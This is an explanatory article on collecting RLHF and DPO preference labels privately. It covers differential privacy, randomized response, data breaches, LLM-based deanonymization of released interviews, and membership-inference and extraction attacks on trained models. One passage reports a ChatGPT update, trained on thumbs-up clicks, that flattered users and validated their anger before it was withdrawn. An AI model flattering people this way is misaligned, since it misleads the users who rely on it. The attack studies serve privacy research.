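# Privacy-preserving collection of sensitive human feedback for AI alignment

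## How human feedback trains models, and the case for collecting it privately

Privacy-preserving collection of human feedback means gathering people's judgements of an AI model's answers while limiting what anyone can learn about the person behind each judgement. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on these judgements. Most are harmless to reveal, such as a preference for the shorter of two recipes. But when the answers concern health, sex, religion, politics or crime, others might infer an illness, a belief or an offence from someone's preference. People who fear this have a reason to misreport their preference or withhold it. Proposed remedies come from statistics and cryptography. Some add random noise to the judgements or to the results computed from them. Others let the company add up the judgements without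 seeing any individual one.

### From a choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but not a good assistant, so developers train it further, including through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect people's comparisons between answers. People find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one themselves, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

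The organisation that gathers the feedback and trains on it (the collector) has the model write two answers to a prompt and shows both to a person (the contributor), who picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. Because the label only compares the two answers, it can be useful for training even when both are wrong.

To learn from many thousands of picks, the collector needs a rule that connects them to some underlying quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the probability of a contributor preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

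$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two scores matters. With equal scores the choice is a coin toss; a lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points 95%.

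*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, presents the formula as a local approximation in which the score stands for whatever the person weighed on those particular prompts. This matters for contested subjects. If two contributors hold opposite views on abortion and label accordingly, a model with one score per answer can only treat their disagreement as randomness.

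There are two common ways to train on the labels. In the older one, the collector trains a second network, the reward model, to score the winning answer $y_w$ above the losing answer $y_l$. This training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

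Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution: the best model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training makes small:

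$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \quad \text{where} \quad h(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\theta$ are the parameters that training adjusts. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen, and is normally the model from which training starts. The value of $h(x,y)$ is positive for an answer that the model makes more likely than the reference does, and negative for one that it makes less likely. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of winners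 relative to losers, measured against the reference.

The contributor's judgement enters this formula only through the choice of which answer counts as $y_w$. Swapping the two answers makes the same example push the model the opposite way. Rafailov and colleagues derive that an example's pull grows with how wrongly the model currently orders the pair, as judged by the label. A false label therefore has more force than a true one on a pair that the model already orders correctly. This is true whether the false label came from a nervous contributor or from noise added for privacy.

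### Who gives feedback, and in what form

Paid annotators supply much of this feedback. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models, often through specialised vendors that deliver labels in weekly batches, and a contract of about half a million dollars is considered small. Chatbot users are a second source. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that an update to ChatGPT that April had used clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as an extra reward signal. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. A third source is members of the public invited to take part. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which compared public opinion with the company's rules for model behaviour, about 1,000 people in 19 countries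 judged answers to prompts on which reasonable people differ.

These people give feedback in several forms. The simplest is a choice between two answers. Many interfaces also ask how much better one answer is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though trainers often reduce the grade to a win or loss. Participants in the OpenAI study ranked four answers at a time and explained their rankings, in their native language if they wished. They also rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add criteria of their own, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published in *CoVal*. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one contributor wanted the model to include the Islamic context and another wanted it to point out patriarchal power. Free text like this can reveal much more about its writer than a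 click. Collectors may also ask for personal details such as age, gender, race and education, which they need in order to tell whose views they have gathered.

Language models now give some, but not all, of the feedback that people used to give. Replacing human feedback entirely would remove most of the privacy problem. Lambert reports that AI-written preference labels are about as good as human ones in academic studies, but that leading laboratories still guard their human labels as a competitive advantage, and that the mix of human and AI data used in the latest models is unknown outside the companies. Sensitive subjects still require human data because an AI judge has no illness or employer, and so must learn from people what a patient or a worker would want. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier training on human preference data had probably influenced how the AI ranker in its study applied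 the rules.

### When a label gives something away

Suppose a man with HIV is comparing two answers to the question of whether someone on effective treatment should tell a new partner about the infection. One answer opens with a warning about endangering others. The other explains what treatment does to the risk of transmission and where to get legal advice. He prefers the second, as many people without HIV would, so this single label is weak evidence that he has HIV. Twenty labels on similar prompts are stronger evidence, and a comment that begins "when I was diagnosed" reveals his status directly.

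Suppose a worker at a data-labelling firm compares two answers on how to organise a union. One lists the first steps, and the other recommends talking to management. Her employer may inspect her labels as a routine quality check. Even if she doubts that a manager will look for union sympathisers, the second answer is the safe choice because one could. If her colleagues reason the same way, the model learns that people prefer the advice to talk to management.

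Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that preferences on political or ethical prompts can expose a person's stance, beliefs or group membership, which could lead to harms such as harassment and employment discrimination. They treat the order of preference as private, and the prompt and two answers as public because these usually come from a model or a public source. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) make the same assumption in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*.

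It suits paid annotation better than feedback from users, who write their own prompts. OpenAI has noted that many people now ask ChatGPT deeply personal questions. When a user clicks thumbs up or down in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to its help page *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, and may then train on it. Removing an email address does little to protect someone who has described their own case in the conversation.

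The subjects that are riskiest for contributors to discuss are also among those where collectors have the most to learn. In the *Collective alignment* study, participants agreed with the AI ranker's reading of OpenAI's rules about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### Differential privacy

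A collector could promise to keep labels confidential, or strip the names. Differential privacy (DP) offers something more exact, a mathematical limit on what a computation can reveal. Let $M$ be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a model with added noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except for one protected item, say one person's label. $M$ satisfies DP with parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

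$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

Any output is therefore almost as likely as it would have been if that one label had been reversed. If epsilon is zero, the two probabilities are equal, so the output carries no information about the label and is useless for training. Methods that add noise to a model's training updates usually satisfy a slightly looser version of this guarantee, which adds a very small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

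Epsilon limits how much the output can change an observer's odds. Someone who wants to know which answer a contributor preferred starts with a guess, sees the output, and revises the guess by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the inequality. That ratio lies between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$, so at an epsilon of 1 the odds change by a factor of at most 2.72 in either direction.

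| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | A guess of 50% can rise to | A guess of 10% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 62% | 15% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 69% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 99.7% |

The last row offers close to no protection in the worst case, though the formula gives only an upper limit and an actual observer may learn much less. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) note in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy* that the literature recommends values below 1 and that practitioners use larger ones. They propose that the data holder first decide how far an observer's odds may move, then derive epsilon from that limit. Under the inequality above, a collector that lets the odds no more than double needs an epsilon of about 0.69.

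The same epsilon can mean different guarantees under different definitions. The inequality above compares two versions of one label, whereas Pathiraja and Reiter compare datasets with and without a person's record. Under their definition, changing an answer amounts to a removal plus an addition, so the limit on the odds becomes $e^{2\varepsilon}$. Under either definition, the guarantee covers only what a contributor's own data adds. If a published model makes it clear that most nurses in some town favour a strike, an observer can draw conclusions about a nurse there who never labelled anything.

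DP methods also differ in where they add noise. In central DP, the collector holds the true labels and adds noise to what it computes or releases. In local DP, each label passes through a randomiser before it leaves the contributor, so the collector receives only the randomiser's output. The inequality then applies to the randomiser, with the contributor's two possible answers in place of $D$ and $D'$. The oldest such randomiser is randomized response, which randomly reports either a person's true answer or another one.

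NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, an explainer from the US standards agency, describes the tradeoff between central and local DP. Central DP needs the least noise, but its guarantee covers only the output, so contributors must trust the collector not to look at their data, share it or get hacked. Local DP removes the need for that trust but is less accurate, because every contributor adds noise separately and the total far exceeds what a central collector would add. The difference matters for the woman at the labelling firm, because central DP would hide her view on unions from anyone who studies the finished model but leave it visible to the people who hold the raw labels, possibly including her employer.

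### The argument in seven premises

The argument for these methods is that they let collectors get honest feedback on sensitive subjects, and train better models with it, without exposing the people who give it. This conclusion depends on seven premises.

1. Feedback exposes people, and so they withhold or distort it. If they already answered freely and truthfully, noise could only make the labels worse.
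2. Known techniques prevent the exposure. Otherwise the collector is inviting candour that it cannot protect.
3. Those techniques have worked at scale elsewhere. A proof about an algorithm does not cover faulty software, a carelessly chosen epsilon or an unaffordable bill, and these come to light in real use.
4. Protected people answer more honestly. The hoped-for improvement in the data comes entirely from this change in behaviour, which no theorem about noise can supply.
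5. The protected labels still train good models. Honest answers are of no use to the collector if the noise drowns them.
6. The collector can still check the feedback. Careless and malicious contributors send labels too, and the techniques that hide an honest person's answers hide theirs as well.
7. The feedback still represents everyone. Small groups often have the most to fear from exposure, and a given amount of noise obscures the views of a few hundred people sooner than those of a million.

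The claim that collectors owe contributors protection, whatever it does for the model, needs only the second premise and the first half of the first. The claim about better models needs the rest, and mathematics helps least with the fourth. *Models Matter*, a study of how to explain DP to the people whose data it covers, starts from the finding that existing explanations do not give people accurate expectations. What they should expect depends on whether the system is local or central. A contributor who misunderstands the protection may hold back despite a strong guarantee or speak freely under a weak one. The third premise has firmer support. When NIST introduced its 2025 guidelines for evaluating DP guarantees, it described the technique as relatively mature and cited successful use by large technology companies and the US Census Bureau. It also warned that a lack of standards makes vendors'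 promises hard to judge.

Several of the premises are in tension. Lowering epsilon strengthens the second but weakens the fifth and seventh, and hiding labels from the collector weakens the sixth. But a noisy label should be compared with the label a collector would get without protection, which may already be false. Given enough labels, a collector can correct on average for the noise it adds, because it knows how much it added. It can't do the same for contributors who hid their real preferences, because it doesn't know how many did so or in which direction, and it can't find out by collecting more labels from frightened people.

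## What a person's feedback can reveal, and to whom

Whether a feedback label exposes the person who gave it depends on who obtains it and what comes with it, such as a name, the prompt, a comment, or the same person's other labels. The evidence of exposure is strong for free text, fair for long runs of ratings, and weak for a single choice.

### Four kinds of protection

People use "anonymous" loosely for four different protections. Suppose the man with HIV who compared two answers about telling a new partner goes on to label twenty prompts about sexual health.

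A rater's labels are *anonymous* if the collector keeps them without his name or anything else that points to him. Even after his name is deleted, a colleague who reads the file may recognise him if he wrote in a comment that he received a medical diagnosis while working as a paramedic in a small town.

The labels are *pseudonymous* if the collector files them under a stable alias, such as worker 4127. The alias lets the collector pay the worker and notice if he clicks at random. But it also links his twenty labels, so anyone who identifies him from one careless comment learns all his other choices too.

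The labels are *confidential* if the collector knows who gave them and promises not to reveal it. That confidentiality can end years later if someone breaks into the server.

A rater's labels are *deniable* if the stored record leaves open what he chose. Suppose his phone reverses each choice with a probability of one in four before sending it. Even if a thief stole the file with the rater's name on every line, the rater could truthfully say that the phone may have changed any given answer. The thief would still learn something, because the phone is three times as likely to send the real choice as the opposite one. Local differential privacy measures this protection with epsilon, which here is the natural logarithm of three, about 1.1.

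Once a rater's name and the file containing his feedback are both exposed, his only remaining protection is deniability. If his labels were randomized, nobody can be sure that a recorded choice is the one he made. This deniability covers only his choices, so if he also sent a comment about his diagnosis, no amount of randomness in the labels will hide it.

### Who could learn what

Six groups of people could learn something from his feedback, and each would get a different part of it.

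| Who | What they could get | What mainly stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| The collector's staff | Labels, comments and conversations, often with an account or worker number | Internal access rules |
| Labelling contractors | The users' conversations that they rate | Removal of usernames and personal details |
| Hackers | Anything that the collector or a labelling firm stores | Security |
| Courts and opposing parties | Stored records that bear on a case | Legal limits on disclosure |
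| Readers of a released dataset | Published text, ratings and personal details | Redaction |
| Users of the trained model | Traces of the training data in the model's behaviour | How little the model memorises |

### Contractors who read conversations

Human reviewers read some chatbot conversations that users may think only a machine sees. Drawing on leaked documents, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several replies. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself. Anthropic confirmed to Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it also uses human review.

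The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the conversations through a model that removes personal information, though it acknowledges that the model can miss some. Contractors also sometimes see a summary of what the user has previously used the chatbot for, in some cases including where the user may live. Much like an alias, such a summary can link today's question about HIV treatment to last month's question about a job at a particular school.

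In *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*, Shibu (2025) reports that contractors for Meta described seeing phone numbers and email addresses in chats. Two said they had seen selfies that users had sent to the chatbot. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see, but that its published policies allow those on personalisation projects to see some of it.

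In all these cases the conversation exposes the user, so randomising a thumbs-up at the end of it would protect almost nothing that matters.

### Hackers and courts

Paid annotators run a different risk, because the firms that hire them know who they are. Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its customers. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported in April that the firm had confirmed a security breach. The breach came through widely used software in which hackers had planted malicious code. An extortion gang, Lapsus$, said it had taken as much as four terabytes of data. The samples it published appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

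Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the gang's claims, so most of the detail comes from people suing Mercor. *Mercor Data Breach*, a web page by the plaintiffs' law firm Hausfeld, cites public reports of about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including Social Security numbers, and about three terabytes of video and identity documents. Mercor faced at least seven class actions by 23 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The plaintiffs allege that the breach also exposed screenshots of contractors' computers, and that Mercor monitored those computers and shared the data with clients.

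None of these accounts mentions stolen preference labels, although Nolan notes unconfirmed reports that hackers may have reached datasets used by Mercor's customers. Even if no labels were stolen, the theft would matter, because a labelling firm has to keep a list of which worker ID belongs to which person, and whoever steals that list can put names on any pseudonymous file of labels that turns up later. A screenshot taken while someone is labelling can also capture their choice.

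Lawsuits can also force a company to disclose its records. In the United States, each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can order a company to keep records it would otherwise delete. Courts often restrict who may see such material, but a company cannot refuse to produce it simply because it promised its users confidentiality. The longer a company keeps records, the more there is to demand. Anthropic stores conversations for up to five years after a user clicks thumbs up or down, and they could be demanded at any time in that period. If a collector only ever received randomised labels, however, a court cannot make it hand over the original ones.

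### Readers of a released dataset

Sometimes the collector publishes the data. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews that its model Claude had conducted with working people about their use of AI. The interviewees were 1,000 people from a general sample of occupations, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. The interviews resemble the comments that collectors request alongside preference labels, and some of the content was sensitive. In the general sample, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work (Anthropic, 2025). One fact-checker, whose colleague had just said they hated AI, told nobody about using it.

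Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested whether ordinary language models with web search could identify the publications that scientists discussed in 125 interview transcripts, which Anthropic had released after redacting some details. Of these transcripts, 24 mentioned at least one publication. The system reported very high confidence in a match for seven of them. Li checked all seven by hand and accepted six, a quarter of the 24 transcripts tried and 5% of all 125. Some of the matches were to a thesis, which identifies the interviewee because it has a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the list of candidates. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

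In several cases, the scientists revealed who they were through details that accumulated as the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions, not through a single remark. A collector that presses contributors to explain their choices more fully would have the same problem.

Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the dataset, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". In Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, an Anthropic spokesperson also said that the participants knew their answers would be public and that the company had attributed none of them to an individual.

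That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic published without permission, but a weaker one to the concern that participants could be identified. In the general sample, the interviewer's script also assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Anthropic kept that promise in its own conduct, but a participant could easily have taken it to mean that nobody would find out who they were.

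In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with their own system on 33 of the scientists who had talked about past research. The system named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They had no list of true identities to check against, so their count, like Li's, depends on human judgement.

To get results they could verify, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a language model with web search a description based on what remained. The model identified 226 of the users correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. The 67% probably overstates the danger to a careful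 contributor, because people who link to their own CVs aren't trying to hide, and the researchers say these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

Another of their tests comes closer to preference data, because it used only opinions about films. For each of 9,781 Reddit users, they made one profile from posts in the main film forum and another from posts in smaller forums, then reduced both to film reviews. They measured how many users the system could match across the two profiles while keeping 90% of its matches correct. It matched 3% of the users who had discussed one film in both places, and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more. Unlike a click, these reviews still contained people's own wording. But ratings without any text can also be enough to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues note that earlier researchers linked anonymous Netflix ratings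 to public profiles on the film site IMDb using a handful of preferences.

This kind of matching needs a second set of opinions on the same subjects, preferably under a real name. Film fans post their ratings publicly, but hardly anyone posts which of two chatbot answers about syphilis they preferred, so preference labels alone are harder to match than film ratings. A collector loses this advantage if it publishes the labels with comments, ages and occupations. None of these studies identified anyone from a single choice.

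### Users of the trained model

People who only use the finished model never see a label. But the labels have changed the model's behaviour, and this can leave traces. A common test for such traces is membership inference, in which an attacker has a record and tries to tell whether it was in the training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, ran it on preference data. Their attacker has a prompt $x$, the winning answer $y_w$ and the losing answer $y_l$, and computes

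$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

As in the DPO loss, $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The difference is large if training made the winner more likely and the loser less likely. DPO pushes the model this way on every pair in its training data, so a large difference suggests that the pair was in that data. Feng and colleagues compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains the language model through a separate reward model. They scored the attack by the probability that a random pair from the training data gets a higher difference than a random pair from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

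| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Open-LLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On the Stack Exchange dataset of questions with competing answers, the attack nearly always identified the training pairs of a DPO model but did little better than guessing with a PPO model. This is probably because a PPO model never trains on the labelled pairs. Only its reward model does, and Feng and colleagues did not attack the reward model. Using PPO did not reduce quality here, since the Mistral model trained with it received a higher average reward than the DPO version.

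On the IMDB data, where the model only had to learn to write positively about films, the attack failed against the larger DPO models. Feng and colleagues explain that these models learn such an easy rule almost at once, and then treat new pairs much like the ones they trained on. If they are right, the privacy risk may be greater on contested subjects, because a model cannot predict one person's view on abortion from a simple rule and so is more likely to memorise the label.

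The attack is also hard to carry out, because the attacker needs the complete pair, the exact probabilities that the model assigns, and a suitable reference model. Someone who downloads an open model may have all three, but a chat user normally does not.

Even a score of 0.93 measures only how well an attacker can tell that a pair was in the training data, not how well they can read someone's choice. Feng and colleagues compared pairs inside the training data with *different* pairs outside it. To test whether a model reveals a choice, a researcher would train it twice on the same pairs, with one label reversed the second time, and see whether an attacker could tell the two models apart. Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can do this. The data Feng and colleagues used also didn't record any one person's judgement, because the winner was the answer with more votes on Stack Exchange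 and the more positive text on IMDB. Knowing that a pair was in the data can still be sensitive if, for example, all the contributors were patients of one clinic.

Extraction goes further than membership inference, because the attacker starts without the record and gets the model to reproduce it. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) got OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, to produce many texts nearly identical to its fine-tuning examples. In one case it repeated a maths problem with the same solution and slightly different wrong options. The paper estimates that ordinary text matching undercounts such memorisation at least tenfold. The technique requires control over the format of the model's input, which companies do not normally give users of closed models. But *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recounts how researchers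 extracted memorised training data from ChatGPT, a closed model, by another method.

The risk to a contributor here comes from the text they write. Barbero and colleagues tried to recover OLMo 2's 939,000 fine-tuning examples, which are questions with model answers, rather than the 378,000 preference pairs its developers also trained it on. Their result is therefore relevant to a user whose prompt contains a medical history and becomes training data. It does not show that anyone can recover which of two answers that user preferred.

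A model can also reveal what a group thinks. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) demonstrated this in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, before turning to private training methods. They trained a model on different regions' averaged answers to the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, gender roles and other beliefs in more than 120 societies. An attacker who had the model's weights but not its training data had a high chance of telling which region a record came from. They stress that the attack works on groups and does not identify individual records. But as with the nurses and the strike, what a model reveals about a group can harm members who never took part, and differential privacy does not prevent that.

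## Randomized response: answers that can be denied

The second premise of the argument is that known techniques can keep individuals from being exposed. The oldest of these is randomized response. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed it for survey interviews, in which people dodge questions out of modesty, fear of seeming bigoted or reluctance to tell a stranger their secrets. Interviewers usually responded by trying harder to win people's confidence, but Warner suggested asking for less information instead.

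### The spinner and the forced answer

Suppose 1,000 workers at labelling firms compare the two answers on how to organise a union, and 400 of them prefer the one that lists the first steps. This is the stigmatised answer, because an employer might hold it against them. In Warner's design, each worker gets a spinner that points to "first steps" with probability $p$ and to "talk to management" with probability $1-p$. She spins it where nobody can see and says only "yes" if it points to the answer she prefers or "no" if it points to the other. If $p$ is above one half, a "yes" suggests that she prefers "first steps". But a colleague who prefers "talk to management" also says "yes" whenever the spinner points there.

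Warner also described a version in which the spinner points to "true" or "false", and the worker then makes a true or false statement about her preference. The statistics are identical, but Warner expected the two versions to feel quite different, because only the second requires some people to lie.

A third version, the forced answer, uses a spinner with three segments, marked "answer truthfully", "say yes" and "say no". Blume, Lai and Lim (2013), in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, credit it to a 1971 proposal by Boruch. Jann (2011), in *Plagiarism and cheating on exams*, illustrates it with segments of 50%, 25% and 25%. With these segments, a worker answers truthfully half the time, and a forced answer matches her real preference another quarter of the time. Her record is therefore right with a probability of 75%, the same as if a phone had reversed one choice in four.

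All three versions keep the true answer with probability $p$ and reverse it with probability $1-p$. For preference labels, software can do this after the contributor clicks.

### Why this is local differential privacy

Local DP requires that no report be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely from a person with one preference as from a person with the other. A worker who prefers the first steps produces a "yes" with probability $p$, and one who doesn't produces it with probability $1-p$. For a "no" the two probabilities trade places. The largest possible ratio is therefore $p/(1-p)$, and setting it equal to $e^{\varepsilon}$ gives

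$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

At an epsilon of 1, $p$ is 0.731, so the procedure reverses about 27% of labels. A forced-answer spinner with the same epsilon would land on "answer truthfully" 46% of the time and on each of the two forced answers 27% of the time.

Weng, He and Zhou (2026) apply this rule to preference labels in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*. They note that the collector can't weaken the guarantee by processing the randomised labels, as long as it has no access to the originals. Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage (2016) proved in *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* that, for a choice between two answers, Warner's design gives the most accurate estimate of any local method at every epsilon, however one measures the error. Any other local method with the same epsilon is equivalent to scrambling Warner's output further, which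 can only lose information.

### Recovering the true share

The collector knows $p$, so it can work backwards from the records to the group's opinion. Let $\pi$ be the true share who prefer the stigmatised answer and $\lambda$ the expected share of "yes" records. These come from people who prefer it and whose answer survived, and from people who don't and whose answer flipped:

$$\lambda = p\,\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,\pi.$$

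Solving for $\pi$ and putting in the observed share $\hat\lambda$ gives the estimator:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\hat{\lambda} - (1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

At an epsilon of 1, the 400 workers who prefer the first steps produce about 292 "yes" records and the other 600 produce about 161, so the expected observed share is 45.4%. Subtracting 26.9 points leaves 18.5, and dividing by 0.462 gives the true 40%.

The division also magnifies chance variation. The variance of the estimate is

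$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi) = \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n\,(2p-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of contributors. Its square root, the standard error, is 3.4 percentage points here, against 1.5 without noise. In 95% of such surveys the collector would get an estimate between about 33% and 47%, instead of between 37% and 43%. It would need about 4,800 workers to regain the lost precision. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, found the same factor when they analysed training on randomised labels, in which $n$ labels are worth only $(2p-1)^2 n$ true ones. For the 1,000 workers, that is 214.

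The extra random variation can still be worth accepting, because labels collected without this protection may be false. Suppose that without a spinner one in ten of the 400 workers hides her preference. The collector would then get about 36% instead of 40%. Warner compared the two methods by their mean squared error, which combines such a bias with the random variation. Its square root gives a typical error of 4.3 points for the direct question and 3.4 for randomized response. If only one in twenty hides her preference, the direct question is more accurate, with an error of 2.5 points. The two methods are equally accurate when about 8% of the 400 hide their preference. With 10,000 workers this share drops to between 2% and 3%, because a larger sample reduces the random variation but not the bias. Warner's comparison assumes that everyone complies with the randomized procedure, and he left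 it to experiments to test whether they do.

### How deniable is a "yes"?

Suppose an employer obtains one worker's record with her name on it, and the record is a "yes". He already knows that 40% of workers prefer the first steps. Of the 454 workers expected to have a "yes" on file, 292 prefer the first steps, so he should now be 64% sure that she does.

| Epsilon | Chance that the record is true | Expected share of "yes" | Standard error | Belief after a "yes" | Belief after a "no" |
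|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 47.6% | 6.4 points | 52% | 29% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 45.4% | 3.4 points | 64% | 20% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 40.4% | 1.6 points | 97% | 1% |

Whether 64% leaves her enough deniability depends on how the harm grows with the employer's belief. Blume and colleagues model randomized response as a game in which people dislike both lying and stigma, and the stigma rises in proportion to the interviewer's belief. In their model, people tell the truth if they dislike lying more than the extra suspicion that a truthful answer brings. If everyone answers a direct question truthfully, a "yes" leaves the interviewer 100 percentage points more suspicious than a "no". With randomized response at an epsilon of 1, the gap is about 45 points. This smaller gap gives real protection to a worker who fears that her manager will become a little cooler toward her with each bit of added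 suspicion.

A worker isn't protected if her employer drops anyone who *probably* supports a union, because a "yes" on file already makes her support 64% likely in his eyes. To keep his belief from passing 50%, the collector would have to lower $p$ to 0.6, an epsilon of about 0.41, and accept a standard error of 7.9 points. An epsilon of 0.5 is slightly too high. At an epsilon of 4, the worker can still say that the spinner may have chosen her answer, but this would be true of only 11 of the roughly 404 workers with a "yes" on file, so nobody has much reason to believe her.

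How much a "yes" reveals also depends on what the employer believed beforehand. If only 5% of workers preferred the stigmatised answer, a "yes" at an epsilon of 1 would raise his belief that this worker did to just 13%. If he already suspected the worker and put the chance at 80%, it would rise to 92%. Deniability is therefore weakest for people already under suspicion. These figures are for a single answer, and further answers on the same theme add to the evidence.

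The blog post *Randomized response, differential privacy, and the elusive biased coin* (2015) points out that DP protects a person even when everyone else in the data has answered openly, and that this unconditional guarantee can require a lot of noise. Planning for that case is reasonable for the worker, despite the common complaint that it makes such calculations too pessimistic, because her employer may well know what most of her colleagues think.

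### More than two options

Many collectors ask for more than a simple choice. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) extends Warner's method to $K$ options. The randomiser keeps the true answer with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other $K-1$ options with equal probability. If $\hat m_j$ is the observed share of option $j$, Kairouz and colleagues estimate its true share as

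$$\hat{\pi}_j = \frac{(e^{\varepsilon}+K-1)\,\hat{m}_j - 1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

With $K=2$, this is Warner's estimator. On a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", an epsilon of 1 keeps the true grade only 40% of the time. A contributor who found A much better is as likely to be recorded at the opposite extreme as one step away. A collector that will reduce the grades to a win or loss anyway should do so before randomising, since the true choice is then kept 73% of the time at the same epsilon.

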